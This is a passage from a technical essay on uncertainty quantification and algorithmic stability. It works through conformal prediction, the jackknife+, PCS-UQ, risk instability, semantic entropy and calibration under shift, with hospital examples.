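where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% target, this needs at least nine scores. With only eight, the rule asks for the ninth smallest, so the interval has to include every possible value.

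The proof does not depend on how the model was trained. If replacing one training patient produced a much worse model, whose 18th smallest error was 12 days, the intervals would be four times as wide but would still have 90% coverage. Instability can therefore make the intervals less useful without making them invalid.

The guarantee requires that the calibration patients played no part in training, a condition that *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) includes in its description of the method. If training patients were used for calibration, their errors would tend to be too small, and a new patient's error would rank near the top more often than it should. The new patient must also come from the same source as the others. A patient at the third hospital, which has a different scanner and older patients, is not exchangeable with patients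 from the home hospital. The 90% is an average over possible datasets, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats coverage for a fixed training set separately.

### Weighing conditions by how likely they are

Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish uncertainty quantification, which weights conditions by how likely they are and gives an estimate, from robustness, which weights every condition in its domain equally and gives a yes-or-no answer.

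With a tolerance of 0.05, the pneumonia model was not robust, because its accuracy was poor at the third hospital. If 70% of its future patients are at the home hospital and 15%, 14% and 1% are at the other three, in order, its expected accuracy is about 0.89, almost the same as the 0.90 at home. The estimate is useful for planning for all the patients together, but a patient at the hospital with the worst results would get little warning from it.

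They recommend uncertainty quantification mainly for individual predictions, where a doctor can use it to decide when to give the model's output little weight. For evaluating a whole model, they often prefer robustness, because nobody may know how likely each environment is. That seems sensible, but it doesn't separate uncertainty quantification from *stability*, which can also be an average. Barber and Samworth's $\beta_P^2$ weights each change to the data, such as deleting one case, by its probability and returns a number, so it would count as uncertainty quantification by this criterion. The jackknife, a common way to estimate a standard error, starts from the same deletions.

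The criterion also fails in the other direction. Duchi and Namkoong's upper confidence limit of 0.278 quantifies uncertainty, but it is the worst case over a set of reweightings that all count equally. Whether the result is a number or a verdict also matters little, because we can turn any estimate into a yes or a no by setting a tolerance, and turn a verdict into a number by finding the smallest tolerance the model would pass.

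So the contrast is between average-case and worst-case measures, and stability has measures of both kinds. The remaining difference is between outputs and outcomes. For example, a rule that always answers 0.5 has a $\beta_P^2$ of zero, however far 0.5 is from the true probability.

### Checking one model or many

The separation also has a practical reason. Developers can check the calibration of a fitted model on held-out data without retraining it. For example, if a model forecasts 0.7 for 1,000 new patients and is calibrated, there is about a 95% chance that between 672 and 728 of them have the infection. A count well outside that range is evidence of poor calibration. To check algorithmic stability, developers have to retrain the model, perhaps many times, and even then they can't certify it without further assumptions.

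Calibration is also hard to check. If 123 forecasts are divided into ten ranges, each range has about 12 on average, so the observed frequency in a range can easily be wrong by 14 percentage points. Wide ranges can also hide errors. Suppose half of a model's forecasts between 60% and 70% are 62%, for cases with a true rate of 52%, and the other half are 68%, for cases with a true rate of 78%. In a single range, the average forecast and the observed rate are both 65%, so the model looks calibrated. Splitting the range at 65% would reveal the errors.

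*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) criticises researchers for still making such choices ad hoc. A separate 2023 paper with the same main title draws a band around the diagonal that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecast would produce, so that readers can tell real miscalibration from noise.

Uncertainty can also be easier to quantify than calibration is to check. Retraining a small regression takes seconds, whereas checking forecasts of who will develop a disease within five years takes five years. The comparison is also not quite fair, because it compares a question about one fitted model with a question about an algorithm. Developers who want to know whether their algorithm usually produces calibrated models also have to retrain it.

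### When the hospital retrains the model

Suppose the hospital retrains the model every month. The 19 errors that set the width of last month's intervals came from last month's model, so the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to intervals that combine those errors with the new model's predictions. Last month's calibration check doesn't apply to the new model either. Both the coverage argument and the practical argument therefore assume that the fitted model stays fixed, and the hospital would have to measure the errors and check calibration again after each retraining.

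Neither the distinction between outputs and outcomes nor the finding that calibrated models can disagree depends on this. If the hospital's model switched between using symptom A and symptom B from month to month, 70% of the patients with a forecast of 0.7 would still have the infection. But a patient with only symptom A would get a forecast of 0.7 in one month and 0.3 in the next.

Retraining can also make a record of past forecasts misleading. Suppose 60% of the patients given a forecast of 0.7 have the infection one month and 80% the next, with equal numbers of such patients each month. Over the two months, these forecasts would look perfectly calibrated, although neither month's model was.

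## Where uncertainty quantification depends on stability

Split conformal prediction does not need a stable algorithm, because it fits the model on some patients and measures the fixed model's errors on others. But a hospital with 200 patients may not want to train on only half of them. If it uses every patient for both training and measuring errors, the errors come from different models than the one that makes the predictions, so it matters how much those models differ.

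### Errors from one model, predictions from another

The jackknife is the simplest way to reuse the data. For each of the $n$ training patients, the developers fit a model $\hat\mu_{-i}$ to everyone else and record its error $R_i$ on the patient they left out. They then fit a model $\hat\mu$ to all $n$ patients and report, for a new patient with features $X$,

$$\hat\mu(X) \pm \text{the } \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest } R_i.$$

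Overfitting doesn't make these errors too small, because no model is tested on a patient it was trained on. But none of these errors comes from $\hat\mu$. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that *predictive inference* with this method has no general guarantee because $\hat\mu$ is always trained on one more patient than any $\hat\mu_{-i}$.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that the jackknife's coverage can be zero when removing one patient from the training data changes the predictions a lot. Suppose an algorithm adds 100 days to every predicted hospital stay whenever it trains on an even number of patients. With 200 patients, each leave-one-out model trains on 199 and predicts well, so the interval is narrow. The full model trains on all 200, so its predictions are 100 days too long and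 the interval never contains the true stay.

Nobody would use that algorithm, but ordinary least squares can cause a milder version of the same failure. Barber and colleagues simulated 100 training cases with between 5 and 200 features and aimed for 90% coverage. With 100 features, the jackknife intervals covered only about 50% of new cases. At that point least squares has just enough coefficients to fit every training case exactly, and removing one case can change them a lot. Coverage recovered when there were many more features than cases. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data exactly, and the researchers used the one with the smallest norm, which is more stable.

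Their remedy, the jackknife+, stops using the full model. It takes the leave-one-out models' predictions for the new patient and attaches to each the error of the same model:

$$\big[\text{a low quantile of } \hat\mu_{-i}(X) - R_i,\ \ \text{a high quantile of } \hat\mu_{-i}(X) + R_i\big].$$

Suppose there are four training patients and the target coverage is 80%. Four models, each trained with one patient left out, predict that a new patient will stay 5, 7, 8 and 12 days. Their errors on the patients left out were 1, 2, 2 and 1 days. If the full model predicts 7 days, the jackknife interval is 7 ± 2, or 5 to 9 days. With so few patients, the jackknife+ interval runs from the lowest value of prediction minus error to the highest value of prediction plus error, which gives 4 to 13 days. It is wider because the four models disagree.

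For every distribution, and every algorithm that ignores the order of its data, the jackknife+ has coverage of at least

$$1 - 2\alpha.$$

A 90% coverage target therefore guarantees only 80% coverage. To see why, suppose we have 19 training patients and one new one. For each pair of these 20 patients, we fit a model to the other 18 and see which of the two it predicts worse. We call a patient strange if they are predicted worse in at least 18 of their 19 comparisons. The interval can miss the new patient's outcome only if that patient is strange.

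There can't be many strange patients, because they are also compared with one another. A strange patient is the worse predicted in all of their comparisons except at most one. If there are $s$ strange patients, they form $s(s-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair is an exception for at least one of the two. Since each strange patient has at most one exception, $s(s-1)/2$ is at most $s$, so $s$ is at most 3. Because the patients are exchangeable, the probability that the new one is strange is at most 3/20, or 15%. For other sample sizes, the same argument gives a limit below $2\alpha$.

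Barber and colleagues show that the factor of two is needed by constructing examples in which coverage falls almost to $1-2\alpha$ in large samples. These examples are contrived, however. In the least-squares simulation, the jackknife+ kept coverage near 90% throughout, with intervals only slightly wider than the jackknife's. On three real datasets, with 200 training cases each, both methods had coverage very close to 90% with ridge regression, random forests and neural networks.

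### What stability adds to the guarantee

Suppose that deleting a training case moves the prediction for a new case by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\nu$. If we widen the jackknife interval by $\varepsilon$ on each side, its coverage is at least $1-\alpha-2\sqrt{\nu}$. If we widen the jackknife+ interval by $2\varepsilon$ on each side, its coverage is at least $1-\alpha-4\sqrt{\nu}$.

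For example, if a nearest-neighbour method averages the outcomes of the $K$ most similar training cases, deleting a case changes the prediction only if that case was among the $K$. This has probability $K/n$, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\nu = K/n$. With 5 neighbours, 5,000 cases and a 90% target, stability gives the jackknife a coverage guarantee of about 84%, where it otherwise has none. The stability-based guarantee for the jackknife+ is 77%, which is lower than the 80% it has without assuming stability. With the same number of neighbours and the same target, stability improves the jackknife+ guarantee only when there are more than 8,000 cases.

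Barber and colleagues compare four methods in this way. The naive interval uses errors on the training data. The jackknife-minmax starts from the lowest and highest leave-one-out predictions, so its interval is safe but usually too wide.

| Interval | Coverage with no stability assumption | Stable predictions for new cases | Stable predictions for the deleted case as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No guarantee | No guarantee | About $1-\alpha$ |
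| Jackknife | No guarantee | About $1-\alpha$ | About $1-\alpha$ |
| Jackknife+ | At least $1-2\alpha$ | About $1-\alpha$ | About $1-\alpha$ |
| Jackknife-minmax | At least $1-\alpha$ | At least $1-\alpha$ | At least $1-\alpha$ |

The condition in the last column is much harder to meet. A nearest-neighbour method usually fails it, because each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so deleting a case changes the prediction for that case. Ridge regression meets the condition, so even its training errors can give valid intervals.

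Chakraborty and colleagues remark that making an algorithm more stable is more likely to lengthen the intervals than to shorten them, because the predictions become closer to a constant and the errors grow.

### Coverage for the training set in hand

The guarantees so far average over training sets, but a hospital has only one. Average coverage of 90% could mean that nine in ten training sets give intervals that always contain the true value, while the rest give intervals that never do. Training-conditional coverage rules this out by requiring nearly every training set to give coverage close to the target.

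Split conformal prediction has this property whatever the algorithm. Once the model is fixed, its errors on the calibration patients are independent draws, so their quantiles are close to the true ones. With $n_1$ calibration patients, the miss rate exceeds

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_1}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. For 1,000 calibration patients and a 90% target, we can therefore be 95% confident that coverage is at least 86%.

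Bian and Barber (2022) show in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that two methods that use the data more fully, the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction, lack the property. For each possible outcome, full conformal prediction adds the new patient to the training data with that outcome, retrains the model, and keeps the outcome in the prediction set if its error is not unusually large. The average coverage of full conformal prediction is at least $1-\alpha$ without any stability assumption.

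Their counterexample for the jackknife+ uses an algorithm that gives each patient a number based on their features. To make a prediction, the algorithm adds the patient's number to those of the training patients, wrapping around like hours on a clock. If the total lands in a marked tenth of the dial, the prediction is sensible, and otherwise it is absurd. When we leave out a training patient and then predict that patient's outcome, the total is always the sum over the whole training set. In about one training set in ten, this sum lands in the marked tenth and every leave-one-out error is small. But a new patient has a different number, so most of the leave-one-out models make absurd predictions for them, and the interval is narrow and in the wrong place for almost every new patient. In the other nine in ten training sets, the errors are huge and the intervals contain nearly every possible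 outcome.

The exact theorem applies to any distribution with continuous features. For a suitably bad algorithm, the probability of drawing a training set that gives almost no coverage is at least $\alpha - 6\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. With a million cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is 7.8%, but below about 38,000 cases it is negative and therefore uninformative. The problem can still occur in small samples. In simulations of linear regression with about as many features as cases, both methods had poor coverage for some training sets. The jackknife+ can therefore average 90% coverage in this setting and still have poor coverage for a particular hospital.

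Bian and Barber also found a compromise in CV+, which works like the jackknife+ but leaves out a large group of patients at a time. Each group gives independent errors for one fixed model, and if the groups are large enough, nearly every training set has coverage of about $1-2\alpha$ or better.

The clock algorithm is extremely unstable, since one patient can move the total anywhere on the dial. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, prove that stability is enough to prevent such failures. Let $\beta$ be the average change in the prediction for a new patient when $m$ more cases join the training data, and widen the jackknife+ interval by $\gamma$ on each side. The miss rate is then below

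$$\alpha + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\min(n,m)}} + 2\left(\frac{2\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{1/3}$$

with probability at least $1 - 3\delta - (2\beta/\gamma)^{1/3}$. The proof treats the $m$ extra cases as an imaginary test set and counts how many the intervals miss. This needs many cases, and the predictions must hardly change when those cases also enter the training data. A similar result holds for full conformal prediction, but there the predictions for the training cases themselves have to be stable.

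The theorem's guarantee is numerically weak. Suppose $n$ and $m$ are both 10,000, $\delta$ is 0.01, the hospital widens its intervals by a day, and 10,000 extra patients would change a prediction by 0.0005 days on average. For a 90% target, the theorem then guarantees coverage of at least 65%, with a probability of 87%. It is mainly useful for showing that stability is sufficient. Liang and Barber also prove that, as the data grow, it is enough for the effect of adding a single case to shrink to zero.

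The guarantee then depends on the algorithm's stability, which the hospital can't certify by testing alone, as Kim and Barber proved. The hospital could use ridge regression, which is provably stable, or apply bagging to its own algorithm. It could also go back to split conformal prediction and accept a less accurate model.

Even training-conditional coverage is an average over patients, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) points out. A model's intervals could cover 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones and still cover 90% overall if a quarter of patients were older. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note that exact guarantees for a given individual are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Developers can still try to make intervals wider for patients whose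 outcomes are harder to predict.

### Building an interval from disagreement

*PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method within the PCS framework that uses an algorithm's instability to determine where intervals should be wide.

They start with several candidate algorithms, compare them on held-out data and keep only the best. They then draw 1,000 bootstrap samples of the whole dataset and refit the chosen algorithm to each. For a new case this gives 1,000 predictions, from which they take the median $q_{0.5}$ and, for a 90% target, the 5% and 95% quantiles. Finally, they stretch the distance from the median to each quantile by a factor $\gamma$:

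$$\big[\,q_{0.5} - \gamma\,(q_{0.5} - q_{0.05}),\ \ q_{0.5} + \gamma\,(q_{0.95} - q_{0.5})\,\big].$$

If the median is 10, the quantiles are 8 and 13, and $\gamma$ is 1.5, the interval runs from $10 - 1.5 \times 2$ to $10 + 1.5 \times 3$, or from 7 to 14.5. For another case with the same median but quantiles of 9.5 and 10.5, it would run only from 9.25 to 10.75.

They choose $\gamma$ using the cases in the dataset. Each bootstrap sample leaves some cases out, so every case has predictions from models that were not trained on it. They raise $\gamma$ until the stretched intervals contain at least 90% of the true values. Stability therefore determines the relative widths of the intervals, which $\gamma$ then scales to fit the observed outcomes.

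The stretching is essential because the spread of the predictions does not include the randomness of the outcome. With a huge dataset, the 1,000 models might all predict that a patient will stay 10 days, give or take an hour, although similar patients stay anywhere from 5 to 20. A large $\gamma$ can correct the average width, but the intervals will still be widest where the predictions differ most, which need not be where outcomes vary most. If all the models make the same wrong prediction, the interval has zero width and no $\gamma$ can widen it. An algorithm that always predicts the same number would have this problem for every case, so the initial check on prediction is necessary. A follow-up method, CLEAR, combines PCS-UQ with another method to capture both sources of uncertainty.

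Agarwal and colleagues tested PCS-UQ on 17 regression datasets with between 768 and 53,940 cases. They compared it with split conformal prediction, a "Studentized" version of it that also models the size of the errors, and the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which replaces the leave-one-out models of the jackknife+ with averages of bootstrap models. All four methods had about 90% coverage. On average, the PCS-UQ intervals were 10% to 20% shorter than those of the two split methods and 5% shorter than those of the jackknife+-after-bootstrap.

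Agarwal and colleagues used test results to pick the best prediction algorithm for each conformal method, which favours those methods because a real user couldn't do this. But each method had to use the same algorithm on all 17 datasets, whereas PCS-UQ could choose a different one for each dataset, and some of its advantage may come from this.

PCS-UQ had no information about the subgroups, yet it kept its average subgroup coverage at the 90% target. Split conformal prediction and the jackknife+-after-bootstrap fell short in some subgroups, while the Studentized version reached the target with wider intervals. When the researchers widened every PCS-UQ interval by a fixed amount instead of in proportion to its width, coverage fell below the target for Miami houses larger than 2,850 square feet. So instability was a useful guide to which houses were hard to price. However, the main comparison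 averages over each dataset's subgroups, which can hide poor coverage in one of them.

For classification, the method averages the predicted probabilities of the bootstrap models and adds classes to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold chosen from the data. On six datasets, the median reduction in set size was 23% to 34%, depending on the conformal method it replaced. On three collections of images, the sets were 21% to 43% smaller than those of the best conformal method. But training 100 networks on one of these collections, CIFAR-100, took 350 minutes instead of 2. A faster version trains one network and adds random noise to its weights. On CIFAR-100 it took 3 minutes, and its sets contained 4.2 classes on average, compared with 3.7 for the full method and 6.5 for the best conformal one. However, this version measures sensitivity to changes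 in the weights, not in the training data.

Agarwal and colleagues don't prove coverage for the method they tested, because it uses the same data to screen algorithms and to choose $\gamma$. They prove it for a modified version that sets aside separate calibration cases. Each calibration case has a smallest $\gamma$ that makes the interval reach the true value. If the true value in the example above were 16, this $\gamma$ would be $(16-10)/3$, or 2. These values of $\gamma$ are exchangeable scores, so the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on stability, although the shape of the intervals does.

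PCS-UQ also leaves out much of the instability that motivated the framework. It keeps only one algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues chose datasets with no missing values to avoid the effects of data cleaning. Those effects were large in the study of children's head injuries.

### Unstable risks for individual patients

Doctors often use a model's estimate of risk directly, without an interval. The medical statisticians Richard Riley and Gary Collins argued in 2023 that many such estimates are too unstable to be used this way. They distinguish four levels of stability, from the average risk over all patients down to the risk of one individual. They recommend repeating the entire model-building process on bootstrap samples to see how much each person's estimated risk changes.

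A model can be stable at the first of these levels and unstable at the last. Suppose a hospital estimates each patient's risk of infection as the share of infections among similar patients, and the true risk is 20%. With 50 similar patients, the estimate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so it could easily be 10% or 30%. If the hospital has 40 such groups, the average estimate over all 2,000 patients has a standard error of 0.9 points. With 5,000 patients in each group, the individual estimates would also usually be within about a point of the truth.

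Riley and Collins also argue that this instability shows up as poor calibration in new patients, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the true risks of the groups vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each group's risk is estimated from 50 patients, more than half the variation between the estimates is noise, and the groups with the highest estimates are mostly those that had more events by chance than their true risk would predict. Among groups with an estimate of 30%, the true risk would average roughly 24%. With 5,000 patients per group, it would average almost exactly 30%.

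So instability from small samples does damage calibration. The two models that each used one symptom disagreed but were both well calibrated, because each had enough data to estimate its own infection rates accurately. To predict whether instability will harm calibration, we need to know whether it comes from noise in the estimates or from a choice between equally good sources of information.

A direct check would find the first problem, because only 24% of the patients with a forecast of 30% would have the infection. The hospital could then correct the forecasts by moving them towards the average. But only refitting the model would show how much a patient's predicted risk depends on which patients were in the training data.

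### Repeated answers as a measure of confidence

A language model's answers to the same question can vary without retraining, because its output is usually partly random. If a model gives five different dates for the same event, a user has good reason to doubt all of them.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, turns this idea into a number. The user asks a question several times and groups together the answers that mean the same thing. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is

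$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten have the same meaning, it is 0, even if no two use the same words. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of one answer would score 2.3, the same as complete disagreement.

Semantic entropy is suited to detecting errors that a model makes up, because the model is likely to make up something different when asked again. It can't detect an error that the model repeats. For example, a model that learned an outdated drug dose from its training data may give that dose in ten answers out of ten, which results in an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present the measure as a way to detect arbitrary errors, not systematic ones.

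The score also depends on the amount of randomness in the choice of words, which most systems let the user reduce. With no randomness, the ten answers would normally be identical and the entropy would be 0, whether or not they were correct. An entropy of 0 therefore does not correspond to a fixed probability of being right. To estimate that probability for a given setting, someone has to collect questions with known answers and count how often the unanimous answers are right. If 920 out of 1,000 are right, a user can reasonably have 92% confidence in unanimous answers to similar questions at the same setting, but not in answers to questions in another subject.

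### Calibration after a shift

The coverage guarantees in this section assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested neural networks' uncertainty estimates when that assumption fails. Calibration generally got worse as the data moved further from the training distribution. Recalibrating the predictions beforehand on data from that distribution was not enough to prevent this, but some methods that average over several models stayed better calibrated.

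Averaging the predictions of several networks can reduce overconfidence. Suppose three networks with different starting parameters are trained to fit the same images, then give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 of being a cat. They can disagree because training did not constrain their predictions for this image. Their average is 0.73, which is much less confident than the first network's prediction. But if all three learned the same shortcut, they might all give 0.99, and the average would also be 0.99.

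Multicalibration protects against some shifts without relying on disagreement. It requires forecasts to be calibrated both overall and within each of many overlapping groups, such as older patients or patients with diabetes. Suppose the infection rate is 20% among younger patients and 40% among older ones, and the home hospital has equal numbers of each. A forecast of 30% for everyone is calibrated there. At a hospital with the same rates in each group but where 80% of patients are older, the overall infection rate is 36%, so the forecast is too low. Forecasts of 20% for younger patients and 40% for older ones are calibrated at both hospitals and for any other mix of ages.

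Kim and colleagues used this property in 2022 to estimate averages in new populations from data collected elsewhere, without knowing those populations in advance. This works only if the shift between populations can be described in terms of the groups and the relation between features and outcome stays the same. If a new strain raises the infection rate among older patients to 50%, the 40% forecast is wrong at every hospital with the strain.

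Stability has little to do with any of these successes or failures. An algorithm trained on 100,000 patients from the home hospital would give almost the same forecasts if we replaced a few of those patients, whether it forecast 30% for everyone or 20% and 40% for the two groups. The arrival of the new strain would not change its stability.

### Could stability replace a direct check?

Low variation between retrained models does not generally show that a model is well calibrated. A rule that always answers 0.5 never varies, but it is calibrated only if the outcome occurs half the time. Among models that already predict well, though, low variation might reliably go with good calibration. If so, developers could assess calibration by retraining a model now, even when the outcomes it predicts take years to observe.

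Researchers could test this by also measuring calibration in the retraining experiment proposed earlier for stability and robustness. They would again compare procedures with similar accuracy, because more data tends to improve accuracy, stability and calibration together. They would have to fit the relation between variation and calibration error at some hospitals and check it at others. If it predicted the error there about as well as a few hundred observed outcomes would, researchers could use stability to estimate calibration error until those outcomes were available.

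The most informative cases would be the patients on whom all the retrained models agree. Suppose that every model gives certain patients a risk of about 90%, and that 90% of these patients have the disease at the home hospital but only 70% do at the third. The predictions would look the same at both hospitals, so the difference could be detected only from the outcomes.
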